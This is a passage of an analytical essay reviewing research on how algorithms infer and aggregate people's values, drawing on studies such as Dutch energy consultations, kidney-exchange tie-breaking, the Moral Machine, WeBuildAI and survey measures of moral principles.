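The 2024 paper proposes a way to check for conflicts between people's choices and their reasons while a consultation is still running. A language model labels the values in each person's written reasons, and the program ranks that person's values twice, once from their point allocations and once from their reasons. It then contacts the people whose two rankings differ most and asks whether it has interpreted their reasons correctly. If it hasn't, their answers help to train the model. If it has, the conflict is real, and the person can reconsider their choices or explain them further. Such conflicts can arise because people don't always choose in line with what they say matters to them.

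The program measures the conflict between the two rankings with the Kemeny distance. Here, the distance adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite orders and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one ranking. With five values, the maximum is 20.

Liscio and colleagues simulated this process with a Dutch language model, RobBERT, using the existing annotations as the participants' replies. The model started with the reasons of 10% of the participants available for training, and each round added another 39 people. For comparison, the researchers also tried choosing people at random and choosing the individual reasons the model was least certain about. All three strategies improved the model at about the same rate and brought it close to its best performance with about 30% of the data.

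One explanation is that the strategy tends to select people who wrote very little. Their reasons produce a ranking full of ties, which is far from the ranking based on their points, but provide hardly any text to learn from. Large distances between the two rankings were also common. The average distance was 8, equivalent to reversing four of the ten pairs, so a large distance did not single out people whose reasons the program had misinterpreted.

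The model was fairly useful. When it replaced the human annotators, the final rankings differed from the originals by an average distance of 1.88, or about one reversed pair. That figure is probably optimistic, because the model had trained on the same texts. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that participants could correct a mistaken account of their values or change their minds, which might be the main benefit of contacting them.

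### Combining 795 rankings

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine 795 of the estimated rankings, giving everybody equal influence. They apply the distance formula to each value's position, where 1 is first and 5 is last, and treat values within 0.05 of each other as tied.

| Exponent | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
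| $p = 2$ | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| $p = 3$ | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| $p = 10$ | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| $p = \infty$ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first at $p = 1$. From $p = 2$ to $p = 10$, cost-effectiveness ranks first, nature second, and the other three values tie for third. At $p = \infty$, all five values tie.

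Both extremes discard most of the information in the 795 people's responses. Cost-effectiveness and nature both have a median position of 2, so the result at $p = 1$ does not show that people rank cost-effectiveness higher on average. At $p = \infty$, a value is placed at position 3 whenever one person ranks it first and another ranks it last, so almost any large group will produce the five-way tie.

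As in the European data, the residuals do not show this loss. At $p = 1$, the largest residual is 3.0, for a person who ranks a value fifth when the consensus ranks it second. At $p = \infty$, the largest residual falls to 2.0, while the mean residual rises by at most 8%.

The value-option matrices lose even more information at $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, because each person's entries can only be 0 or 1. At $p = 2$, each consensus entry is the share of people who connect the value with the option. The highest are 45.2% for leadership under the municipality option, 39.6% for self-determination under the residents' option and 34.9% for nature under large-scale generation. All are below 50%, so at $p = 1$ every entry becomes 0, as if no option promoted any value. At $p = \infty$ every entry becomes 0.5, because for each combination at least one person made the connection and at least one did not.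 The largest residual falls from 1 at $p = 1$ to 0.5, but everybody is now 0.5 away from every entry. A program that scored the options with either of these matrices would rate all six the same, whatever the value weights, while the means at $p = 2$ preserve the differences.

The all-zero result also depends on which matrices the program combines. Liscio and colleagues report that, after the corrections, a person's matrix has an average of 15.7 ones in its 30 cells. If that average holds for the 795 people, at least one cell must contain a 1 for most of them, so the median could not be 0 in every cell. The matrices that Lera-Leri and colleagues combine have only about 2.8 ones per person, and their averages closely follow the annotators' counts. These matrices therefore seem to record only the reasons people wrote, without the assumptions in the starting matrix.

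In such a record, a 0 usually means that the participant didn't mention the value. Participants could explain only the options to which they gave points, so anyone who gave the market option no points has a 0 for cost-effectiveness under that option, even if they think markets are cheap. A fairer average would leave out people who couldn't answer or chose not to. The matrix also has no negative numbers, so it cannot show whether an option harms a value or is unrelated to it.

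The top-ranked value also depends on the analysis. Cost-effectiveness comes first in the average of the combined rankings, but leadership comes first when the program uses only the reasons and last when it uses only the points. The consultation's organisers, who read the reasons themselves, concluded that the landscape mattered most overall. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid a single ranking by grouping the same participants around several agreements.

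### What written reasons add

Reasons can distinguish people who make the same choice. Liscio and colleagues give the example of solar panels, which one household may install to help the environment and another to save money. A city that knows which motive is more common can design its next subsidy accordingly. Reasons can also reveal values that a questionnaire's designers did not think of, such as preserving the Frisian landscape, which a general list of human values is unlikely to name.

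Written reasons can also correct a plausible guess about why people made their choices. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) studies a later Participatory Value Evaluation on the transition to new forms of heating, in which respondents set sliders instead of dividing points. Their written explanations suggest that ideals such as freedom of choice and "togetherness" mattered more to them than cost. An analyst with only the slider positions could easily have assumed that people were choosing what they thought was cheapest.

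In Súdwest-Fryslân, 500 of the 1,376 participants (36%) gave no reasons. The program can still rank their values from their points, but the starting matrix then guarantees that cost-effectiveness comes first or joint first, because of what other people wrote. Leaving these participants out avoids attributing to them reasons they didn't give, but it also removes their points from the result. A consultation could instead ask people who give no reasons to choose from the values that others have mentioned. That would take less effort than writing, but it would bring back the fixed list that open questions were meant to avoid.

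## Value weights estimated from repeated choices between cases

Some surveys describe two concrete cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and ask which should have priority, without mentioning values. From enough of these choices, a program can estimate how much weight the respondent gives each feature of the cases. This method suits decisions that recur in the same form, and respondents don't have to say in the abstract how much age should matter relative to health.

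However, the resulting weights are attached to features rather than values, and people can care about the same feature for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Most thought that time on the waiting list should count. Some saw it as a sign of urgency, some saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve people in the order they joined. A weight for waiting time could reflect any of these reasons.

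### From choices to weights

Researchers often analyse such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a form of logit model that dates from 1952. (Developers also use it to learn from people's ratings of AI responses.) In the version with features, the chance of choosing case A over case B depends on the weighted difference between them:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_j \beta_j\,(A_j-B_j)$$

$A_j$ and $B_j$ are the amounts of feature $j$ in the two cases, such as the patients' ages, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that feature. If the sum on the right is $d$, the chance of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. That is 50% when $d$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The program looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

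Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, fitted this model to 8,092 choices between patients. Written as logit weights, their estimates take 2.42 off a patient's score for being 70 instead of 30, 2.03 for having had five alcoholic drinks a day instead of one a month, and 1.23 for having skin cancer in remission. Consider a 70-year-old who rarely drank and has no other health problems, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. Their scores are -2.42 and -3.26, a difference of 0.84, so the model gives the older patient a 70% chance of being chosen. If the younger patient had rarely drunk, the older patient's chance would fall to 23%. (These weights assume that the published table lists the scores in the wrong order. As printed, they do not combine in the way the model requires.)

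The size of a person's weights depends on how consistently they choose as well as on what matters to them. Two people may care about age and health in the same proportion, but if one chooses less consistently, the program gives that person smaller weights for both. A program that averages weights across people therefore gives more influence to those who choose more consistently, although nobody chose this.

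### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who have willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several combinations often tie. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use lay people's moral judgements to break those ties.

The researchers began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four characteristics that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 to consider, 5 to ignore) and general health (44 to consider, 9 to ignore) came next. Only 18 people suggested considering whether the patient had dependents, and the researchers left that out.

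They then reduced each of the three characteristics to two possibilities, which gave eight patient profiles, and asked another 289 people to choose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. The program fitted a single model to all the choices, so it estimated how a randomly selected participant would choose, not what each person valued. When each profile had its own score, the young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old patient who drank more and had skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

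Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, object to using these scores as measures of social benefit. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it does not follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. The objection is right, and it would matter a great deal if the algorithm weighed the number of patients against their scores, because one patient with a score of 1 would then outweigh four with scores of 0.24 each. Freedman and colleagues avoided such trade-offs because they had never asked about them. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach it.

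Freedman and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulating five years of a kidney exchange 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for every profile, but with them the top profile was matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993 hardly changed the results, so in this use only the ranking of the profiles mattered. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and would want doctors, patients and donors involved before a real exchange used such an algorithm.

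### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas, and in each one the visitor chooses which of two groups the car should spare. Awad and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Nature* in 2018, wanted to understand how people make these judgements. Noothigattu and colleagues used the same data to build a system that could make the decisions itself. Their dataset contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, all self-selected visitors to the site.

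Their system estimates a separate set of weights for each person, covering 23 features. These include the number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are of particular types, such as pregnant women, doctors or dogs. The model is a probit, which works much like a logistic model but uses a curve based on the normal distribution. The system then averages the 1.3 million sets of weights and chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum. The average is the consensus at $p = 2$ in the distance formula.

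When the car has to decide, the system uses a single averaged model of the population, because there would be no time to hold a vote among a million individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with this averaged model, the choice of voting rule makes no difference. The Borda rule, plurality voting and many others would all choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum. To check how much is lost by averaging, they compared the system's choices with a Borda vote over preferences sampled from individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

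That test shows that the shortcut closely approximates a vote among the estimated models, but not that the models represent people well. Each person made about 14 choices, which is seldom enough to estimate 23 weights accurately. In simulations with 20 features and 30 choices per person, the estimated weights led to the same winner as the true ones only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. That should hold for random errors, but not for errors caused by a misunderstanding that many visitors share.

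Averaging also raises a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose that 60% of people want the car to spare the young, 40% want it to spare the old, and both groups feel equally strongly. The average favours the young, so the minority loses every time in dilemmas that depend on age. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this method of averaging, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests rules designed to give groups a fair share of the decisions over time. The second paper treats models of countries from the Moral Machine as voters and compares these rules with a single model trained on everybody's answers, over 100 rounds of decisions. Taking turns is much harder to defend when the decision is who dies than when a city funds a project every year, since sparing an old person today does not compensate anyone for the death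 of another tomorrow.

### WeBuildAI

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with people who had a stake in how 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, distributes donated food. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, had no stake in the outcome and never saw the models that represented them. The charity collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

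The researchers recruited three staff members, six donors, six volunteers and representatives of eight recipient organisations. Interviews with stakeholders had already suggested which features mattered, including distance, poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated their weights from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then compared what the estimated weights and their own rule would decide and selected the one that represented them better, a check that the Dutch energy study did not include.

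For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda rule. A dispatcher sees the top recommendations with an explanation and makes the final decision.

Participants also set how much each stakeholder group should count. Without these influence weights, a group's influence would depend on how many of its members the researchers happened to recruit. If all 23 models had counted equally, the recipient organisations would have had eight votes and the staff three. Giving the two groups equal influence would make each staff member's model count 2.67 times as much as a recipient organisation's. Asking participants to set the weights is better than leaving influence to recruitment, but they could only divide it among the groups that took part, which did not include the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that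 these people knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

When tested on past donations, the algorithm sent more food than the dispatchers had to recipients in greater need, without longer drives. Participants said they were confident in their own models and considered the collective algorithm fair. This is some of the best evidence that people accept such an algorithm, although it comes from a small group of volunteers who spent months building it. Eight of the 23 did not complete all the individual sessions. Lee and colleagues also found that the way participants built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

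### Whether people give the same answer twice

All three projects assume that a person who chooses one patient today would choose the same patient next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people 60 choices about which patient should get a kidney in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices recurred across sessions, with the patients and features in a different order. The larger of the paper's two studies analysed responses from 52 people.

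When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. Their answers to the three controversial choices were less stable. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. People gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time in this case.

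The measure cannot fall below 50%, so that figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person to this question would differ roughly one time in five, and a survey that asks only once records just one of them.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Instability was greatest where a person's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logit model predicts this, because it makes the choice close to a coin toss when $d$ is near zero, so some instability is compatible with stable values. It is still a problem for estimating weights, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, because close calls reveal most about how a person trades one feature against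 another. Answers to easy questions are stable but nearly the same for everyone.

To test whether the weights themselves change, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap is surprisingly small, but the two figures are not fully comparable, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 choices, whereas the models of different people used all their sessions. Simulated participants who followed one fixed rule reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions. About half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could therefore come from too little data, and the rest suggests that people change how they decide.

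Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who had passed the attention checks. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. The rates may be higher among the public, because the people who kept returning were probably more conscientious than those who didn't.

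In the larger sample, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. Relying on fewer features could mean that people had worked out what mattered to them, in which case a program should use their later answers. It could also mean that they were tired and had stopped reading the whole description, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

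These differences affect how well a model represents someone. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for people for whom both were stable. The models for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time. So people who find a moral question hard, or who are still making up their minds, are less well represented than people with simple and settled views.

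Pooling everyone's answers doesn't solve this. Keswani and colleagues trained a language model on all participants' answers, and it predicted individuals' answers less well than the individual models did. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also found that individual models outperformed group models. Pooling is safer for estimating what a group prefers, because random changes in people's answers largely cancel out. In Boerstler and colleagues' example, patient A received 52.9% of all choices. They suggest that unstable answers make this lead uncertain, but with only 52 participants, a different sample could have reversed it even if everyone had answered consistently.

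### What a forced choice leaves out

The main objection to these surveys is that they record only which of two cases a person picked. Suppose 100 people compare two patients who need a kidney and differ only in age. Sixty would give it to the younger patient, and 40 think age should not count and the hospital should draw lots. The survey doesn't offer a lottery, so the 40 pick at random and about 80 people choose the younger patient. The model then records 80% support for a rule that 40% of people reject. An algorithm that always selects the higher score gives the kidney to the younger patient every time. Freedman and colleagues' survey included four pairs that differed only in age, and participants who objected to using age still had to choose.

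The weighted sum also cannot express how some people reason. Half of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other rules. For example, some thought waiting time mattered only once a patient approached five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis rises. A constant weight would count an increase from one year to three as much as an increase from five to seven. Some participants wanted to use a feature such as dependents only to break ties, because they thought the feature unfair to people without children. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because the description lacked information they wanted.

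Given enough choices, more flexible models could learn the thresholds, but they could not recover an objection to the question itself. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* makes this point about algorithms that assign students to schools, and argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back progress towards social justice. For instance, a family's ranking of the available schools cannot express the view that the city should improve the worst ones. The paper argues that preferences are a useful signal but should be supplemented with more expressive forms of participation.

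One response is to let people object to features before the choices begin. Freedman and colleagues asked which characteristics a policy should ignore, and left race out of the profiles because most people found it unacceptable to consider. This works for features that most people reject, but the ten people who wanted to exclude age were outnumbered, and the later survey gave such people no way to raise that objection. WeBuildAI goes further by letting participants write their own rules, which can include exceptions and constraints.

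Designers can also restrict what the weights are used to decide. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their system only for cases that the law does not settle and where no technical means can avoid harm, and they hope to add ethical principles that would take precedence over it. One of these could be a rule of equal treatment, but then the survey would not be used to decide whether to adopt that rule, which may be the question people disagree about most.

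The most direct answer is to let people reject options. In Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues' *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), people rate the options and state which ones they find acceptable. Any number of options can pass, including none. Under the simplest rule, an option passes if a fixed share of people accept it. Another rule protects minorities by letting a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable and rank low enough. Larger groups can block more. With ten options, 30% of the population could block one that all of them rank ninth or tenth.

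This would help less with a choice between two patients. By the same formula, a group can block one of two options only if it contains more than half the population, so a minority has no protection. Refusing both patients is not a sensible answer either, because an available kidney would go to waste. People who favour drawing lots could declare both patients acceptable, but their answers would look the same as those of people who had no view. It would make more sense to ask people whether they consent to the policies themselves, such as priority for the young, priority by waiting time or a lottery. Choices between patients could then be used to fill in the details of a policy that people had already accepted.

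## Whether a survey question measures the value or principle it stands for

Asking people about the policies themselves has the further advantage that the question and the decision concern the same thing. Researchers who reuse a general survey can rarely do this, so they rely on proxy items, which are questions that stand for a value or principle nobody wrote them to measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a question measures what researchers take it to measure. This differs from reliability, which is how little the answers depend on chance. A question about how often someone goes to church could be a very reliable measure of churchgoing and still a poor measure of how much they value tradition.

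### Tradition, hedonism and permissiveness

Trevorrow and Ajmeri base their scores for tradition and hedonism on one portrait each, where the usual scoring averages two. Suppose that the two portraits for a value measure it equally well and that people's answers to them correlate at 0.4. The reliability of a single portrait is then 0.4, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The reliability of the average is higher:

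$$\frac{2\times 0.4}{1+0.4}\approx 0.57$$

Noise accounts for 60% of the variation between respondents with one portrait and 43% with two. This noise hardly affects country averages, because random errors largely cancel out over 1,500 people, but it matters more when the program combines individual respondents' answers.

Errors that many respondents share do not cancel out. Leaving out the second tradition portrait, about modesty, can shift a whole country's score, however many people answer. The narrower measure that results may be better for a decision about public holidays, but researchers should then say that it measures attachment to customs rather than tradition.

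The use of "not religious" to mean "permissive" in the 34-country data is harder to defend, because it makes the two values exact opposites by definition. Imagine 100 people:

| | Sexually permissive | Sexually strict |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 25 | 35 |
| Not religious | 20 | 20 |

The coding counts 40 of the 100 people as permissive, which is close to the true number of 45. But it misclassifies the 25 who are religious and permissive and the 20 who are neither, 45 people in all. Non-religious people who aren't permissive clearly exist, since non-religious Georgians disapprove of divorce on average. A question about casual sex, for example, would have measured permissiveness more directly and let respondents score high on both values or low on both.

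Even when people name a value in their own words, they may mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI systems to behave. They coded the descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. But some of the people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the system to share unpopular views. A program that counted mentions would record broad agreement among people who could easily disagree about whether a particular response was truthful. The coding also involves judgement, and two people who coded the same sample of descriptions reached a kappa of only 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

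### Small differences in living standards

The proxy for ethical principles has a deeper problem, because the answers do not separate the two principles it is meant to distinguish. Trevorrow and Ajmeri treat agreement that differences in living standards should be small as support for the egalitarian principle, and disagreement as support for the utilitarian one, but a supporter of either principle could give either answer. They acknowledge that the mapping is not purpose-built and serves to demonstrate their method.

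A utilitarian has a standard argument for small differences, which is that money does more good for the poor than for the rich. Economists often represent this by treating a person's welfare as the logarithm of their income. Take one person with €80,000 and another with €20,000, and move €1,000 from the first to the second:

$$\ln\frac{21{,}000}{20{,}000}\approx 0.049 \qquad \ln\frac{79{,}000}{80{,}000}\approx -0.013$$

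The poorer person gains almost four times as much welfare as the richer one loses. On this assumption, a utilitarian would keep redistributing until the incomes were equal, unless doing so reduced total income too much, for example by discouraging work. Two utilitarians with the same principles could therefore answer the survey question differently because they disagree about economics.

An egalitarian may have reason to disagree with the statement. Trevorrow and Ajmeri define egalitarianism as maximising the welfare of whoever is worst off. By this definition, an egalitarian should prefer a society where incomes range from €35,000 to €100,000 to one where everyone has €30,000, because the worst-off person is better off, even though incomes are less equal.

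The coding counts people who disagree as utilitarians, but many of them are probably neither utilitarians nor egalitarians. Some believe that people who work harder deserve more. Others think people are entitled to keep what they acquired fairly, and would object to a tax that took it away even if the tax increased total welfare.

Some respondents may simply be content with how things are. When the European Social Survey asked in 2018-19 whether a fair society distributes income and wealth equally, average agreement on a five-point scale ranged from 2.62 in Norway to 3.93 in Italy. Respondents in a country with small differences in income and wealth may see less need to reduce them further, so it would be odd to conclude that Norwegians care less about equality than Italians do.

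Trevorrow and Ajmeri introduce a smaller distortion by leaving out neutral answers when they build a country's principle preference. If 40 people agree, 10 disagree and 50 are neutral, the egalitarian share is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Counting each neutral person as indifferent, with a value of 0.5, would give 0.65.

Even a perfect measure of attitudes to income would not show how people want a group to combine its values. To find that out, researchers would have to describe a disagreement and ask respondents how to settle it. They could present two plans for a city. One would suit most districts but leave one district far from what it wanted. The other would bring that district closer to what it wanted but suit the others less well. The answers would still depend on the example, but they would at least be about how to combine values.

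### Scales written for the purpose

Psychologists and sociologists have written longer questionnaires about moral and distributive principles, and these show how much a single question leaves out. The best known for utilitarianism is the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues presented in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017). Earlier research had mostly asked whether people would sacrifice one person to save several. People with psychopathic traits tended to give the "utilitarian" answers, which was puzzling because utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody.

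According to Kahane and colleagues, utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It requires people to give everyone's well-being equal weight, including that of distant strangers, and it permits them to harm innocent people when this does more good overall. The scale has five statements about the first idea, impartial beneficence, and four about the second, instrumental harm. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reproduces the statements. One is that a person is morally required to sacrifice their own leg if nothing else would save another person's life. Another is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

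Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts of utilitarianism, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, were independent in the general population. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. The two parts were closely linked only among moral philosophers. A single score for how utilitarian someone is can therefore be the same for a person who donates a kidney to a stranger and a person who finds torture acceptable.

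The two parts may not be independent everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* used a Chinese version and reports Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of statements go together, with a maximum of 1. Alpha was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements combined. If the statements vary about equally, two independent parts would give a combined alpha of only about 0.72, and 0.89 implies that the two parts correlate at about 0.7. Participants may really have seen the two ideas as connected, or some may have tended to agree with whatever they read, which would raise both scores because agreement always counts as utilitarian.

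Kahane and colleagues advise against describing utilitarianism to people and asking whether they support it. Promoting everyone's happiness sounds attractive in the abstract, but many people reject it once they see what it demands, and people who endorse utilitarian principles in general terms don't tend to reject the opposing ones. The same problems could affect any method that, like Trevorrow and Ajmeri's, starts from people's preferences between principles.

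The Basic Social Justice Orientations scale is closer to the subject of the living-standards question. *Principles of the Just Distribution of Benefits and Burdens* (Liebig, Hülle and May, 2016) introduced a version with eight statements about four principles. Equality means everyone gets the same, need means everyone's basic needs come first, equity means reward in proportion to contribution, and entitlement means status or family background should count. The paper found that answers in three German surveys fell into these four groups. *Measuring attitudes toward distributive justice* (Hülle, Liebig and May, 2018) assessed the scale with the same surveys and judged it valid.

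The European Social Survey later asked people in 29 countries about one statement for each principle. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.96 for equity, 3.89 for need, 3.39 for equality and 2.16 for entitlement. The average respondent therefore agreed both that hard-working people should earn more and that income and wealth should be equal, which is a problem for any coding that treats equality as one end of a single scale. An online panel in three of the countries answered the four statements twice, about six months apart. The reliability of single answers, estimated from their stability, ranged from 0.32 to 0.65. People were more consistent about whether they agreed than about how strongly, with 60% to 82% staying on the same side or remaining neutral.

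| Measure | Statements | What it separates | Evidence of reliability or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-standards question | 1 | Nothing beyond agreement and disagreement | One answer cannot show its own reliability |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | 9 | Impartial beneficence, instrumental harm | Alphas of 0.79 and 0.86 in a Chinese version |
| Basic Social Justice Orientations, short version | 8 | Equality, need, equity, entitlement | Four separate factors in three German surveys |
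| The same scale in the European Social Survey | 4 | The same four principles | 0.32 to 0.65 over about six months |

None of the four justice principles is utilitarian, and the Oxford statements don't address how equal a society should be. Researchers who study these attitudes evidently don't regard utilitarianism and equality as opposites. Neither scale would provide an exponent. Someone who thinks everyone's well-being counts equally could accept the median, the mean or the midpoint, since all three can give every member the same influence weight.

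### The veil of ignorance

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also assume that respondents answered from behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They make this assumption because people who realised they were in a minority might otherwise pretend to be egalitarian to move the result towards their own values.

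But ruling out pretence only requires respondents to be honest, which is a much weaker assumption than that they don't know their own position in society. A person on a low income may sincerely believe that differences should be small, and may believe it partly because their income is low. The European Social Survey's data on equality are consistent with this. Agreement falls as household income and years of education rise, and it is higher among people without paid work. These relationships are modest. The correlation with education is -0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers. Respondents' own positions therefore seem to influence their views on equality, but most of what they think does not follow from those positions in any simple way.

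Experiments that put people behind a veil of ignorance also suggest that people don't reason this way unprompted. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman found that participants were more willing to help the greater number if they had been asked to imagine being equally likely to be any of the people affected by a decision. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues had people choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member. If people already reasoned this way, the veil should have made little difference.

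It is not very surprising that the two veils moved people towards different principles, because philosophers have never agreed on what one should choose behind a veil. Rawls thought that people would protect the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would maximise average welfare. In the five-country example, a person who might turn out to be any of the five would be 0.218 from the consensus on average under the median, and 0.58 at most. Under the midpoint, the average would be 0.262 and the maximum 0.36. Someone who looks at the average would therefore pick the median, and someone who fears the worst case would pick the midpoint. So even if the assumption were true, it would not determine the exponent.

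### Importance without a range

Even if a survey asks about the right value, in words that everyone understands the same way, the answer may be unusable as a value weight. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices with several objectives, have long warned that "how important is safety to you?" has no definite answer until people know how much safety is at stake.

Suppose a city is choosing between two designs for a junction. Design A costs €10 million and would leave 10 serious injuries a year. Design B costs €30 million and would leave 9. A resident says that safety is twice as important as cost, so a program weights safety at 0.67 and cost at 0.33. On each objective, it scores the worse design 0 and the better design 1. A's weighted total is 0.33 and B's is 0.67, so the program recommends B, which means paying an extra €20 million to prevent one serious injury a year.

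Now suppose that B would leave only 2 injuries. B is still the better design for safety and the worse one for cost, so the program gives the same scores whether B prevents one injury or eight.

The resident surely can. Suppose that, after some thought, they would have the city spend €4 million to prevent one injury a year. To represent that view, the weights have to be proportional to what each difference is worth to them:

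| Injuries under B | Worth of the safety difference | Cost difference | Weight for safety | Weight for cost | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | €4 million | €20 million | 0.17 | 0.83 | A |
| 2 | €32 million | €20 million | 0.62 | 0.38 | B |

The resident's attitude to safety is the same in both rows, but the correct weight more than triples. "Twice as important" is roughly right for the second row but badly wrong for the first.

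A common remedy is swing weighting. The analyst describes an imaginary design with the worst level of both injuries (10) and cost (€30 million), and asks which one the resident would improve first. In the first case, the resident would cut the cost to €10 million, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. The resident then rates the other improvement, from 10 injuries to 9, relative to the first. If they give it 20 points, the weights are 100/120 for cost and 20/120 for injuries, which are the 0.83 and 0.17 in the table.

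This is a serious problem for a reusable value system, because researchers build it before anyone knows the options. Scoring options from -1 to 1 helps a little, because the ends of the scale need not move with each new set of options, but somebody still has to define them. A weight of 0.54 for tradition is a trade-off only if respondents knew what promoting tradition "as much as possible" would mean, and the portraits in the European Social Survey do not mention options at all. In the kidney surveys, by contrast, participants saw that one patient was 30 and the other 70, so the estimated weights refer to a known difference.

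Importance ratings also don't require respondents to make trade-offs, so someone who rates everything as important hasn't said what they would give up. In PRISM, participants rated how important seven qualities of an AI response were to them, from 0 to 100. The averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality, 87 for fluency and 81 for safety, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same rating.

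### Stated priorities and rated responses

PRISM lets researchers compare what people say matters to them with what they reward. Participants first rated the seven qualities, then held several conversations with AI systems. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these responses, rated by 1,396 participants. It looked at relative priorities, meaning how a person rated one quality compared with the other six.

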